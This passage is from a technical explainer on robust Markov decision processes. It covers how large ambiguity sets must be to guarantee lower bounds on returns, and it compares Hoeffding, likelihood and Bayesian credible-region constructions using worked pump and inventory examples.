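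The interval misses the true rate in three of the four rows, but the bound is wrong in only one of them. With a true rate of 0.70, the risky action is better than estimated, so the lower bound still holds. With a true rate of 0.10, the estimate is badly wrong, but this doesn't affect the bound because the planner doesn't take the risky action. The bound fails only when the planner takes the risky action and its true rate is below the interval. This happens in the last row, although the risky action is still the better choice there, since 0.52 is more than 0.5.

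So a set that contains the true model is sufficient for a valid bound, but not necessary. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) makes the same point about robust optimisation in general, citing earlier work on sets that contain every distribution within a given divergence of the observed one.

### How far the actual confidence exceeds the stated level

In this example, if the true success rate is 0.6, the interval from 500 trials misses it in about 0.5% of logs, far below the permitted 5%. About half of these misses are harmless because the true rate is above the interval, so the bound is wrong in roughly one log in 400. If the true rate is 0.45, the interval misses it in about 0.6% of logs, but the planner almost always takes the sure action, so the bound is wrong in fewer than one log in a million.

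The bound is too high in fewer than 0.5% of logs with either 20 or 500 trials, whatever the true success rate, so a user who asked for 95% confidence gets more than 99.5%.

Most of this excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a wider interval than these data need. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) points out that the inequality's margin depends only on the number of observations, not on their values, which can make it conservative for small samples. For instance, the margin is 0.30 for both 12 and 20 successes in 20 trials, although a true success rate below 0.86 would produce 20 successes less than 5% of the time. A better interval would still leave some excess. If it missed in exactly 5% of logs, half of them on each side, the bound would hold in at least 97.5%, because only misses on one side can make it fail.

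The Hoeffding interval gives more confidence than the user asked for, so it needs more trials before it favours the risky action. At a 60% success rate it needs 185 trials, whereas a one-sided bound from the exact binomial distribution needs 80. A planner with 100 trials who uses the Hoeffding interval therefore takes the sure action, even though the data support the risky one at the requested confidence.

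Petrik and Russell found a similar excess in simulations in 2019. In one test, a single action led to five possible next states with values from 1 to 5, and they generated 200 datasets of each size. A 95% confidence level allows about 5% of the bounds to be too high, but none were, whether the sets came from Hoeffding's inequality or from the posterior. Zero failures in 200 datasets is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well below 5%. They also found no failures on RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states and two actions, or on a model of a growing animal population, where they required only 90% confidence.

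They attribute the excess to the property that made it safe to choose the policy from the same data. A set that contains the true model gives a correct bound for every policy and every vector of values, but the user needs a correct bound for only one of each. Methods that don't require the set to contain the true model are meant to reduce this excess.

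## How large must the set be to contain the true model?

The coverage theorem needs an ambiguity set that contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$. To build one, planners usually divide $\delta$ equally among the $SA$ state-action pairs and apply the union bound.

The union bound holds however the errors at different pairs are related, and it is only slightly stricter than a bound that assumes independence. With 250 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, each set may fail to contain the true transition probabilities at its pair with probability at most 0.0002. If the errors were known to be independent, this limit would be 0.000205.

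### Deriving the radius

Suppose the log holds $n$ transitions for some pair, with observed frequencies $\bar p$ and true distribution $p^\star$. The distance between them is twice the largest amount by which the frequencies overstate the probability of any group $Q$ of next states:

$$\lVert\bar p-p^\star\rVert_1=2\max_{Q}\big(\bar p(Q)-p^\star(Q)\big)$$

The overstatements and understatements must cancel, so each kind makes up half of the distance. The maximising group contains all the overstated states.

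For a single group chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an overstatement of $\psi/2$ or more to $\exp(-n\psi^2/2)$. There are $2^S-2$ groups to consider, because the empty group and the group of all states have no error. A second union bound, this time over groups, gives

$$\Pr\big[\lVert\bar p-p^\star\rVert_1\ge\psi\big]\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\psi^2/2}$$

Weissman and colleagues published this inequality in 2003, and the proof above follows a simpler version by Petrik and Russell. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta/(SA)$, solving for $\psi$ and rounding $2^S-2$ up to $2^S$ gives the standard radius:

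$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

The $2/n$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the $2^S$ from the groups of next states, the $SA$ from the state-action pairs and the $1/\delta$ from the confidence level.

With 6 states, 2 actions, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 transitions per state-action pair, the radius is about 0.44, so the worst case can move 0.22 of the probability to the least valuable next state at every step. Reducing the radius to 0.1 requires about 1,930 transitions per pair. With 50 states and 5 actions, the same radius requires about 8,600 per pair, or more than two million in total.

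In the pump example, only three pairs are unknown, and with two next states there are only two groups. With ten weeks of data on each lubricant, the radius must be 0.98, not the 0.4 we used for illustration. The larger radius lowers the robust return for lubricant A from 2.70 to 1.59. Reducing the radius to 0.4 would take 60 weeks of data on each lubricant.

### Why the number of states matters so much

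In the problem with 50 states, the logarithm in the formula is 43.2. The groups of next states contribute 34.7 of this, the pairs 5.5 and the confidence level 3.0. Because the confidence level contributes so little, raising it from 95% to 99.9% makes the radius only about 4% larger.

The radius of the set grows only as $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states, because $2^S$ is inside a logarithm and a square root. Petrik and Russell write that the size of the set grows linearly with $S$. The number of transitions needed per state-action pair does grow linearly, and since the number of pairs grows too, the whole log of transitions must grow about quadratically, as they say.

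The error itself can grow as $\sqrt S$, so the factor is not just a product of the proof. In *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) argued that a published inequality with no dependence on $S$ may be wrong. They showed that when the true distribution gives every next state the same probability, every quantile of the error is of order $\sqrt S$ as $n$ grows. The average distance in this case is about $\sqrt{2(S-1)/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.06 with 50 states and 8,600 transitions. A normal approximation puts the radius needed for a miss probability of 0.0002 at about 0.085, not far below the formula's 0.1.

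The formula is much looser when the process can reach only a few next states. If it moves to one of two states with equal probability, the average distance after 8,600 transitions is below 0.01. A planner who knows in advance which next states are possible can count only those in the formula. With 10 possible next states instead of 50, a radius of 0.1 requires about 3,100 transitions per pair.

Inferring the possible states from the log is riskier. In their 2019 experiments, Petrik and Russell shrank the Hoeffding sets by treating any transition missing from the log as impossible. But a next state with probability 0.01 is missing from 37% of logs with 100 transitions, and the shrunken set then excludes the true model.

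Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller radius for problems where the planner knows the order of the states' values, such as an inventory problem where more stock is never worth less. Only groups made up of the $k$ most valuable states then matter, so $S$ replaces $2^S$ and the 50-state problem needs about 2,500 transitions per pair. A set of this size may not contain the true model, but its worst case is still low enough for any values in that order.

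### Likelihood regions and other distances

Another approach includes every distribution under which the log would be reasonably likely. The observed frequencies have the highest likelihood, and the log-likelihood of any other distribution $p$ is lower by $n$ times the relative entropy, so the region is

$$\Big\{p:\ \sum_i\bar p_i\log\frac{\bar p_i}{p_i}\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Petrik and Russell attribute such sets to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, and object that they lack finite-sample guarantees. The usual choice of $\varepsilon$ assumes a sample large enough that $2n$ times the relative entropy approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. In *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*, Ramani (2023) reports that the sets Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem built from observation histories also have only asymptotic guarantees.

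The objection applies to the chi-squared radius, but not to the shape of the region. Ramani gives a radius for the same region that is valid at every sample size:

$$\varepsilon=\frac1n\log\left(\binom{n+S-1}{S-1}\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

This is his formula with $\delta/(SA)$ as the failure probability for each pair. For 6 states, 2 actions and 100 transitions, it gives a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.086 from the chi-squared approximation. The radius is larger partly because its guarantee is proved to hold for small samples. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) improves on the counting argument commonly used for such radii, most of all when $n$ is small.

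Ramani also derives radii for several other distances. Their numerical values are not comparable, so the table compares the sets on the same example. The problem again has 6 states and 2 actions, the confidence level is 95%, and one next state has never appeared in 100 transitions. The last column gives the highest probability of that state under any distribution in the set.

| Distance | Basis of the radius | Highest probability of the unseen state |
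|---|---|---|
| L1 | Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound | 0.22 |
| L1 | Bound on the average error, plus a margin | 0.30 |
| Hellinger | Derived from the row above | 0.51 |
| Relative entropy (likelihood region) | Finite-sample bound | 0.21 |
| Relative entropy (likelihood region) | Chi-squared approximation | 0.08 |
| Chi-squared | Chi-squared approximation | 0.15 |
| Relative entropy with $p$ and $\bar p$ exchanged | Chi-squared approximation | 0 |

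All the finite-sample sets allow the unseen state an implausibly high probability. A next state with a true probability of 0.06 would remain unseen in only 0.2% of such logs. The last row has a zero because exchanging the two distributions makes the distance infinite for any model that gives an unseen state positive probability. If the unseen state is possible, that set excludes the true model however large its radius.

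The sets in the first two rows have the same shape, but their radii come from different proofs. Ramani's L1 radius is $\sqrt{S/n}+\sqrt{(2/n)\log(2SA/\delta)}$. With five actions, it is smaller than the other radius only above about 650 states. He also gives a radius for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between states, but that radius contains constants that nobody knows how to compute.

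Ramani proves that if the radius shrinks to zero as the data grow, the robust return converges to the best return under the true model. This holds for any distance that bounds the L1 distance, as all those in the table do. With enough data, the robust policy is optimal.

Ramani also limits how far the robust return can be from the optimum. If no reward exceeds $C$ in absolute value and the set lies within an L1 distance $\psi$ of the observed frequencies, the gap is at most $2C\psi/(1-\gamma)^2$, with the same confidence that the set contains the true model. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\psi=0.1$, this limit is 20, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 10. Reducing it to 1 would take about 770,000 transitions per state-action pair in the 6-state problem. The actual gap is usually smaller, because the limit assumes the worst case throughout. In Ramani's simulations,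 the bound on the return was already correct in every trial at radii smaller than his theory prescribes.

He also studied *s*-rectangular sets, which limit the distances for all the actions in a state jointly. He found that once each set is large enough for the finite-sample guarantee, the fully rectangular set is the least conservative in the family he considered. This is probably because the guarantee limits each action's error separately, so a joint limit must allow every action's error to reach its maximum at once. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* gives fast solution methods for sets that cap the sum of these distances, but these methods don't reduce the cap that coverage requires.

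### Narrower intervals for rare next states

The frequency of a rare next state varies much less than Hoeffding's margin allows for, and Bernstein-type inequalities take this into account. In the version that *Optimal Rates for Estimation of Two-Dimensional Totally Positive Distributions* (2020) states, the frequency of an outcome with probability $x$ is within $y$ of $x$ with probability at least

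$$1-2\exp\Big(-\frac{n\,y^2}{2(x+y)}\Big)$$

Suppose $n=1{,}000$ and the permitted failure probability is 0.0002. Hoeffding's margin is then 0.068 whatever the next state's probability $x$. This version's margin is smaller when $x=0.01$, at 0.026, but larger when $x=0.5$, at 0.106. The planner doesn't know $x$, but can include every value of $x$ that is within its margin of the observed frequency.

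In experiments so far, the refinement has made little difference. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) compared the two on RiverSwim with 100 transitions per state and action. Both L1 sets guaranteed a return of 490 at 95% confidence, and the Bernstein set guaranteed the same return at 50% confidence. This suggests that the planner could guarantee 490 with no data and that both sets were too wide to improve on it. Behzadian and colleagues also tried Bernstein versions of their bounds and saw little difference.

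### When the counts depend on the outcomes

All these radii are derived for an $n$ fixed before the data arrive. Ramani assumes the same number of independent transitions for every pair, and Petrik and Russell use this design in their experiments. In their theory, they assume nothing about how the earlier operator chose actions, but they still treat the counts as fixed in their proof. In a log from real operation, the counts are random because, even under a fixed policy, how often the operator visits a state depends on earlier outcomes.

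Suppose the pump operator uses each lubricant until the first failure and then switches. A lubricant with 20 recorded transitions then always has 19 good weeks and one failure, so the observed frequency of good weeks is 0.95 whatever the true probability. If the true probability is 0.5, a set built for 20 transitions is certain to miss it. A run that long is very unlikely at that probability, and over all logs this operator's sets still miss rarely enough. But the claim that a set based on 20 transitions misses with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$ is false.

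Other stopping rules can break the guarantee entirely. Suppose an operator checks the data every week and stops when the true probability falls outside the interval. The set then excludes the true model every time the operator stops. Given unlimited time, the operator is certain to stop, because random fluctuations eventually exceed any margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. An operator would have to know the true probability to follow this rule exactly, but stopping a trial when a lubricant looks unusually good also makes the set more likely to exclude the true model.

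The planner can repair the guarantee by making it hold for every possible count. Imagine that someone drew an endless list of next states for each pair in advance, and that each use of an action reveals the next entry on its list. The observed frequencies are then averages over the first $n$ entries, however the operator behaved. If the log has at most $T$ transitions, another union bound over $n=1,\dots,T$ covers them all:

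$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S\,T}{\delta}}$$

For a radius of 0.1, the 50-state problem now needs about 11,600 transitions per pair instead of 8,600, and the 6-state problem about 4,100 instead of 1,930. (Here $T$ is the total that the log would then contain.) More refined inequalities that hold at all sample sizes at once carry a smaller penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$.

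A Bayesian planner doesn't need this correction. The posterior depends only on the recorded transitions, so the operator's reasons for stopping or switching don't affect it, as long as those reasons depended only on what is in the log.

### Credible regions from posterior samples

In the Bayesian version, the set for each pair is a credible region centred on the posterior mean. Its radius is the smallest $\psi$ for which the true distribution is farther away than $\psi$ with posterior probability less than $\delta/(SA)$. There is no general formula for this radius, so a computer estimates it by sampling:

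1. Draw many models from the posterior.
2. For each state-action pair, average the drawn distributions to get the nominal one.
3. Measure the distance from each drawn distribution to this average, and sort the distances.
4. Take the $1-\delta/(SA)$ quantile as the radius.

Petrik and Russell's published algorithm takes the $1-\delta$ quantile, so the user must supply $\delta/(SA)$ in place of $\delta$. Behzadian and colleagues state the division explicitly. Omitting it would be a serious mistake, because 250 independent sets that each hold 95% of the posterior together contain the whole model with a probability of only about three in a million.

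For the pump log, with uniform priors and two possible next states, the radius can be calculated exactly. It is 0.54 for lubricant A, compared with 0.98 from the Hoeffding formula. The exact calculation raises the robust return from 1.59 to 2.02. The percentile criterion for a single lubricant gave 2.34.

The advantage can be larger. In the RiverSwim test by Russel and colleagues, the credible region guaranteed a return of 2,278, compared with 490 for the Hoeffding set. Petrik and Russell found only a slight advantage on the same problem with an uninformative prior, but their Hoeffding sets treated missing transitions as impossible.

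#### How many draws are enough?

Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws per pair and assumed that the sampling error was negligible. This is reasonable for the 12 pairs of RiverSwim, where about four draws lie beyond the required quantile. With 250 pairs, the permitted tail probability is 0.0002, so on average only 0.2 of the 1,000 draws lie beyond the quantile. The algorithm then returns the largest of the 1,000 distances, which is too small for about 82% of pairs.

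A new draw is farther away than all of the first 1,000 about once in 1,001 times, five times as often as permitted. If the pairs are independent, the expected coverage over all 250 pairs is $(1000/1001)^{250}$, or 78% instead of 95%. About 5,000 draws would raise the average to 95%, but it would take more than 42,000 to be 95% sure that the radius is large enough at every pair. Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes little compute, but more complex models need Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces correlated draws and so requires even more of them. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the method works with enough draws and leave how many are needed to later research.

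The coverage theorem doesn't need the union bound, so the planner can treat each posterior draw as a complete model. For each draw, it divides every state-action pair's distance from the average by a typical distance for that pair, and records the largest ratio. The $1-\delta$ quantile of these ratios, multiplied by each pair's typical distance, gives all the radii at once. The resulting set is still rectangular, and it contains the required share of the posterior by construction. The quantile is also much easier to estimate, since 50 of 1,000 draws lie beyond it when $\delta = 0.05$.

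### What an informative prior adds

A uniform Dirichlet prior assumes no relationship among the next-state probabilities except that they add up to 1. Often the planner knows more about how they are related. Petrik and Russell describe an inventory in which the next stock level is the present level minus demand. Demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, so the planner has to estimate only one number instead of a whole distribution.

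After 100 observations of demand, even a very vague prior leaves a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1 for the mean. With 95% probability, the resulting distribution of the next stock level is within about 0.16 of the nominal one, compared with a Hoeffding radius of 0.36 for one state-action pair with five next states. The advantage increases in a larger problem where the same demand applies in every state, because all the sets then contain the truth or miss it together. The planner doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among them, so the radius stays at about 0.16, whereas the Hoeffding radius would be 0.93 with 50 states, 5 actions and 100 transitions per pair.

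A hierarchical prior shares information between states less rigidly. It assumes that their transition probabilities are similar and estimates from the data how similar they are. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) tested shared information on an invasive species whose population follows a known type of growth curve. The credible regions were somewhat less conservative than the distribution-free sets. In both the inventory and the population problem, the gain depends on the assumed relationship being right.

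### State-action pairs with no data

If an action was never logged in some state, the Hoeffding radius is infinite and the set contains every distribution. In the worst case, the process then moves to the least valuable state with certainty. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so the same happens whenever the radius is at least 2. This applies to state-action pairs with up to 4 logged transitions in the 6-state problem and up to 21 in the 50-state problem. With no data, a likelihood region also contains every distribution, because all of them have the same likelihood.

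The bound can still be useful despite this, because the robust policy avoids an untried action if another action in the same state has enough data to give it a higher worst-case value. The bound is weakened more when a state has no well-tested action, because that state's low value then lowers the values of other states.

The rule that treats missing transitions as impossible fails for state-action pairs that were never tried, because it leaves them with no possible next state. The planner has to use the full set for these pairs.

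In the Bayesian version, the set for an untried pair depends entirely on the prior, unless a hierarchical prior brings in data from similar pairs. The effect of a uniform Dirichlet prior depends on the number of states, even though the prior looks neutral. With two next states, the credible region contains almost every distribution, so an untried fourth lubricant would have a robust return of 1.01, barely above the trivial bound of 1.

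With 50 next states and 250 state-action pairs, the same prior gives a radius of about 1, because nearly all distributions drawn from it spread their probability over many states. The worst case can therefore move only half of the probability to the least valuable state. An action that always leads to the same next state is at a distance of 1.96 from the nominal distribution, far outside the credible region. If the untried action works like that, the region excludes its true distribution, even though the region has a posterior probability of 99.98%.

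## Does a Bayesian guarantee carry over to the frequentist setting?

The coverage theorem also holds in the frequentist setting, but sets that meet its condition in the Bayesian setting often fail to meet it there. A credible region can hold 95% of the posterior for every possible log and still contain the true model in far fewer than 95% of logs, or, for some true models, in none.

The theorem carries over because a set that contains the true model gives a correct bound whether the model or the log is random. Behzadian and colleagues change only the assumption, which becomes

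$$\Pr_{D}\big[P^\star\in\mathcal P(D)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

for the fixed model $P^\star$ that generates the data. They add that a radius computed from posterior samples cannot readily be used to satisfy this assumption, so they use concentration inequalities for their frequentist sets.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

One link between the two kinds of coverage always holds. Let $m(P)$ be the miss rate of the set at model $P$, meaning the fraction of logs generated by $P$ for which the set leaves $P$ out. Suppose we draw a model from the prior and then a log from that model. We can compute the overall probability of a miss by averaging over models first or over logs first, and the two answers must agree:

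$$\mathbb E_{P\sim\text{prior}}\big[m(P)\big]=\mathbb E_{D}\Big[\Pr\big[P^\star\notin\mathcal P(D)\mid D\big]\Big]\le\delta$$

For every log, a Bayesian set misses at most $\delta$ of the posterior, so its miss rate averaged over the prior is at most $\delta$. By Markov's inequality, the models with a miss rate of $\delta'$ or more have a total prior probability of at most $\delta/\delta'$. At 95% confidence, models that the set misses in at least half of the logs they generate can make up as much as 10% of the prior, and models that it misses every time can make up as much as 5%.

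A company that plans maintenance for many pumps may care mainly about the average miss rate. If the pumps' survival probabilities are distributed like the prior, at most about 5% of the bounds will be too high. Even if the prior is somewhat wrong, the average miss rate is at most $2\delta$ as long as no model is more than twice as common among the pumps as the prior implies. This result is much less useful to a regulator who has to approve one particular pump and doesn't trust the company's prior.

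By the same calculation in reverse, a set with 95% frequentist coverage at every model excludes at most 5% of the posterior probability on average over logs, whatever the prior. It can exclude much more for the planner's actual log.

Simulations that draw the true model from the prior can hide the difference between Bayesian and frequentist guarantees. Petrik and Russell did this in their 2019 test with five next states. One of their methods, which fits the set to a single value function, gave bounds that were too high in about 5% of datasets, the requested rate. If they drew a new model for each dataset, the result confirms the average above. If they used one model throughout, the 5% applies only to that model. Neither version tests models that are unlikely under the prior. Their RiverSwim test is better evidence for the frequentist reading because its true model is a standard one that does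 not come from the prior. The credible regions gave no bounds that were too high there, but the test covers only one model.

### A bound that is wrong in every log

Suppose an action succeeds with unknown probability $p$, the prior for $p$ is uniform, and the log contains 10 trials. The planner reports the 95% lower credible bound, the value that $p$ exceeds with posterior probability 0.95.

The lowest bound comes from a log with no successes. The posterior is then a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes) with parameters (1, 11), and it gives $p$ a probability of $1-(1-x)^{11}$ of being below $x$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

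$$x=1-0.95^{1/11}\approx0.0047$$

The bound is therefore at least 0.0047 for every log. If $p=0.004$, the bound is always too high, even though its posterior probability of being correct is 95% for every log. This doesn't contradict the averaging result, because the prior assigns less than 0.5% probability to values of $p$ below 0.0047.

The miss rate varies a good deal with $p$:

| True success probability | Logs in which the bound is too high |
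|---|---|
| 0.004 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.63 | 7% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0% |

Averaged over all values of $p$ between 0 and 1, the miss rate is exactly 5%. The pump's weekly survival probability is probably well above one half, and in that range the miss rate of the Bayesian bound for a single lubricant never exceeds about 8%, so the bound is nearly a frequentist one.

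An error of 0.0007 in a probability may matter if success is worth a lot. Suppose a success gives a reward of 1,000 and a safe alternative always gives 2. After 10 failures, the credible bound on the risky action's return is 4.65, so the planner chooses it. If the true success probability is one in 10,000, the risky action's average return is 0.1. A frequentist who uses the exact binomial distribution gets a lower bound of zero from the same 10 failures and chooses the safe alternative.

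A Bayesian can reply that someone who expects successes to be this rare shouldn't use a uniform prior. That is correct, but the guarantee then depends on a judgement about rare events that ten trials are too few to test.

### Why the two readings agree for large samples

With enough data, Bayesian and frequentist guarantees mostly agree, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under its conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which for transition probabilities is the observed frequencies. The Gaussian's covariance matrix is $I(P^\star)^{-1}/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations and the Fisher information $I$ measures how much one observation reveals about the parameters. Across repeated logs, the estimate varies around the truth with the same covariance. A lower bound set 1.645 standard deviations below the estimate therefore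 has about 5% of the posterior below it and is above the true value in about 5% of logs.

Lobo and colleagues use the theorem to study the size of ambiguity sets in the limit. Their formula centres the posterior on the true parameter. This must be shorthand, because the posterior's centre moves with the data, and if it were always at the true parameter, every credible interval would contain the true value. They assume that the log covers every state-action pair infinitely often in the limit, that the prior becomes negligible and that the estimate is asymptotically Gaussian.

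For a single lubricant, the Bayesian and frequentist bounds converge quickly as data accumulate. With 9 good weeks out of 10, the Bayesian lower bound on the survival probability is 0.636 and the exact frequentist bound is 0.606, which correspond to returns of 2.34 and 2.20. The probability bounds differ by about 0.0015 with 90 good weeks out of 100, and by about 0.0001 with 900 out of 1,000. The safety margin that both methods subtract from the observed frequency shrinks much more slowly, as $1/\sqrt N$.

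Planning problems often violate the theorem's conditions, though.

#### Impossible transitions

The theorem requires the true parameter to lie inside the range of possible values, not on its edge. In the trial example, a log of $n$ failures gives a lower bound of about $0.051/n$ on the probability of success. This bound is positive for every $n$, so if success is impossible, it is wrong however much data the planner collects.

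Most transitions in a typical MDP are impossible. For example, a pump cannot go from new to worn out in a week, and an animal population cannot grow a hundredfold. Suppose that in the 50-state problem with 5 actions, one action always leads to a trap worth 0, and each of the other 49 next states is worth 1. All 100 logged transitions go to the trap. With a uniform Dirichlet prior over the 50 next states, the posterior mean gives the trap a probability of only 101/150, about 0.67, because the prior counts as one observation of each state.

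The true distribution is 0.65 away from this mean. The credible region for this pair, which may leave out 0.0002 of the posterior probability, has a radius of about 0.5, so it excludes the true distribution. This happens every time, because the action always produces the same log. The worst distribution in the region gives the trap a probability of only about 0.92, so the robust expected value is roughly 0.08, while the true value is 0.

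More data makes the error smaller but never restores coverage. For large $n$, the true transition probabilities are about $98/n$ from the posterior mean, while the radius is roughly $84/n$, so the truth stays outside the radius as both shrink. After 1,000 transitions, the robust value is too high by about 0.007. The posterior in this example is not close to a Gaussian because the uncertain probabilities are all near zero.

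A planner who knows which next states are impossible can avoid the problem by leaving them out of the prior. Behzadian, Russel and Petrik (2019), in *High-Confidence Policy Optimization*, took this information from the data. They used a uniform prior over the reachable next states and acknowledged that it contained knowledge of the non-zero transitions in their simulated datasets. The resulting sets exclude the true model whenever a possible next state is missing from the data, as do Hoeffding sets that treat missing transitions as impossible. A prior chosen after seeing the data also doesn't give a true posterior, which weakens the Bayesian guarantee.

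#### Pairs with few observations

The theorem requires many observations of every state-action pair, which even a large log may not provide. If a pair never appears in the log, its credible region comes from the prior alone and is the same for every such log. Its frequentist coverage is then either 100% or zero, depending on whether the region contains the true distribution. A competent operator's log tends to omit many pairs, because the operator avoided actions that looked bad.

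#### Many next states

The influence of a uniform Dirichlet prior grows with the number of states $S$. The prior shifts the estimate of the expected next-step value by an amount of order $S/n$, while the standard deviation is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The shift is small relative to the standard deviation only when $n$ is much larger than $S^2$, which is 2,500 for 50 states.

Suppose 25 of the 50 next states are worth 1 and the rest 0, and the true probability of reaching a valuable state is 0.2. The uniform prior over states implies a Beta(25, 25) prior for this probability, which is strongly concentrated near one half. With 100 transitions, the posterior mean is typically 0.30, and the 95% lower credible bound on the expected value exceeds the true value of 0.2 in about 95% of logs, whereas the planner asked for a failure rate of 5%.

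The usual L1 credible region would not fail here, because with 50 next states it is so wide that its worst-case value is below 0.1, well under the true value. Credible regions may therefore have been safe in simulations partly because they are larger than necessary. A Bayesian method that removes this excess size also removes the protection it gives against a bad prior.

### Matching priors

Statisticians call a prior "matching" if its credible bounds have frequentist coverage close to the stated level. For one unknown probability, the standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with parameters (½, ½). With 10 failures in 10 trials, its 95% lower bound on the success probability $p$ is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0047 under a uniform prior. The bound still fails in every log when $p$ is below 0.0002, but this range is about 24 times smaller than under the uniform prior.

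A more pessimistic prior removes the problem completely. The exact binomial lower bound equals the credible bound from a Beta(0, 1) prior, which adds one imaginary failure and no imaginary successes. This prior is not a proper probability distribution, but its bound is valid for every $p$ if we set it to zero when the log has no successes. In the pump example, this bound gives the return of 2.20.

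This does not extend easily to a whole MDP. A prior that matches for one quantity generally does not match for another, and the return depends on all the transition probabilities in a way that changes with the policy. The extra failure in the pump example was easy to place because a breakdown is always the worse outcome. In a larger problem, the worst next state may depend on the policy and the data.

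### The value function depends on the log

Even when the prior is harmless, a Bayesian can use a smaller set than a frequentist. The Bellman lemma requires the set's worst case to be low enough only at the robust value function $\hat v$. Petrik and Russell point out that $\hat v$ does not depend on $P^\star$ in the Bayesian setting, because it is a known vector once the log is fixed. The planner can therefore check the condition at $\hat v$ alone, which takes one posterior quantile of $(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}\hat v$ for each state-action pair.

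In the frequentist setting, the log is random, and errors in its observed frequencies change $\hat v$. An inequality for a fixed vector therefore doesn't apply.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose all 50 next states are equally likely, and someone who has seen 100 transitions assigns a value of 1 to each state that appeared at least three times and 0 to the others. On average, the states with value 1 account for 59% of the observed transitions but only 32% of the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the value function was fixed in advance, gives a 95% margin of 0.12, so the lower bound is typically 0.47, far above the true value of 0.32.

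The Bayesian correction is too small in this case. The posterior mean lowers the 59% to about 50%, and the 95% credible bound is about 0.43. If the true distribution came from the uniform Dirichlet prior, some states would be much more likely than others, and the states that appeared often would usually be the likely ones. The bound would then be right 95% of the time, even though the data determined the values. It fails here because the true probabilities are equal, which is very unusual under that prior.

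A real planner instead computes its values from the Bellman equation, and they often depend only weakly on the counts for the present state-action pair. The dependence disappears if the process can never return to a state and the numbers of sampled transitions are fixed in advance. The values of the next states then depend only on data from later states, which are independent of the present pair's counts, so an inequality for a fixed vector is valid at each step. In a problem with loops, however, overestimating the probability of a transition can raise the estimated value of the state it leads to.

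A frequentist who cannot rule out this dependence can use a bound that holds for all value functions, which introduces the $2^S$ in the Hoeffding radius. In the 50-state problem with 5 actions, estimating expected next-step values to within 5% of their range takes about 8,600 transitions per state-action pair with this bound, compared with about 1,700 for a single value function fixed in advance.

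#### Splitting the log

The other solution is to use separate data. The planner uses one part of the log to choose a policy $\pi$ and a vector $v$ that is meant to lie below the policy's true values. Given that part, both are fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the second part. For every state $s$, it gives a number $g_s$ that is a lower bound on $(p^\star_{s,\pi(s)})^{\mathsf T}v$. Let $\varepsilon\ge0$ be the smallest number for which

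$$v(s)\le r_{s,\pi(s)}+\gamma g_s+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state }s$$

The policy's true value in each state $s$ is then at least $v(s)-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, by the argument that proved the Bellman lemma. This bound holds with the same confidence as all the $g_s$ holding together. If $v$ was pessimistic enough, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the lower bound is $v(s)$.

Only the 50 pairs that the policy uses need a bound, so the second part needs about 1,400 transitions per pair to reach the same precision. However, the first part no longer contributes to the final bound. If $v$ is even slightly too high in one state, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ also multiplies the correction by ten at $\gamma=0.9$.

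### Sets that the planner tunes on the data

The same difficulty arises when the planner adapts the shape of the set to the problem. Behzadian and colleagues replace the L1 distance with a weighted one, $\sum_i w_i\lvert p_i-\bar p_i\rvert$, and choose the weights from an estimate of the value function. This is valid in the Bayesian setting because the weights are fixed given the log, and the planner then recomputes the radius so that the new set holds the required share of the posterior.

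For the frequentist version, *High-Confidence Policy Optimization* contains a bound for one state-action pair whose weights are sorted from largest to smallest:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i w_i\lvert\bar p_i-p^\star_i\rvert\ge\psi\Big]\le2\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}2^{S-i}\exp\Big(-\frac{\psi^2n}{2w_i^2}\Big)$$

The planner chooses $\psi$ so that the right-hand side, multiplied by the number of state-action pairs, $SA$, is at most $\delta$. The 2021 version reverses this inequality, requiring $\delta$ to be at most this product. A radius of zero would satisfy the reversed condition, so implementations should use the inequality in the 2019 paper.

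The bound holds for weights that don't depend on the data. Computing the weights from the same log as the radius amounts to choosing the set after seeing the data, so Behzadian and colleagues advise using a separate dataset for each.

In their next sentence, which begins with "However", they write that reusing one dataset for both "does compromise the percentile guarantees" in their experiment. The "However" suggests that a "not" is missing, but the wording is the same in the preprint and the published version, and neither gives failure rates with the sentence to settle what they meant. Even if they meant that reuse did no harm, they would have shown this only for their test problems. It is safer to assume that reuse can break the guarantee.

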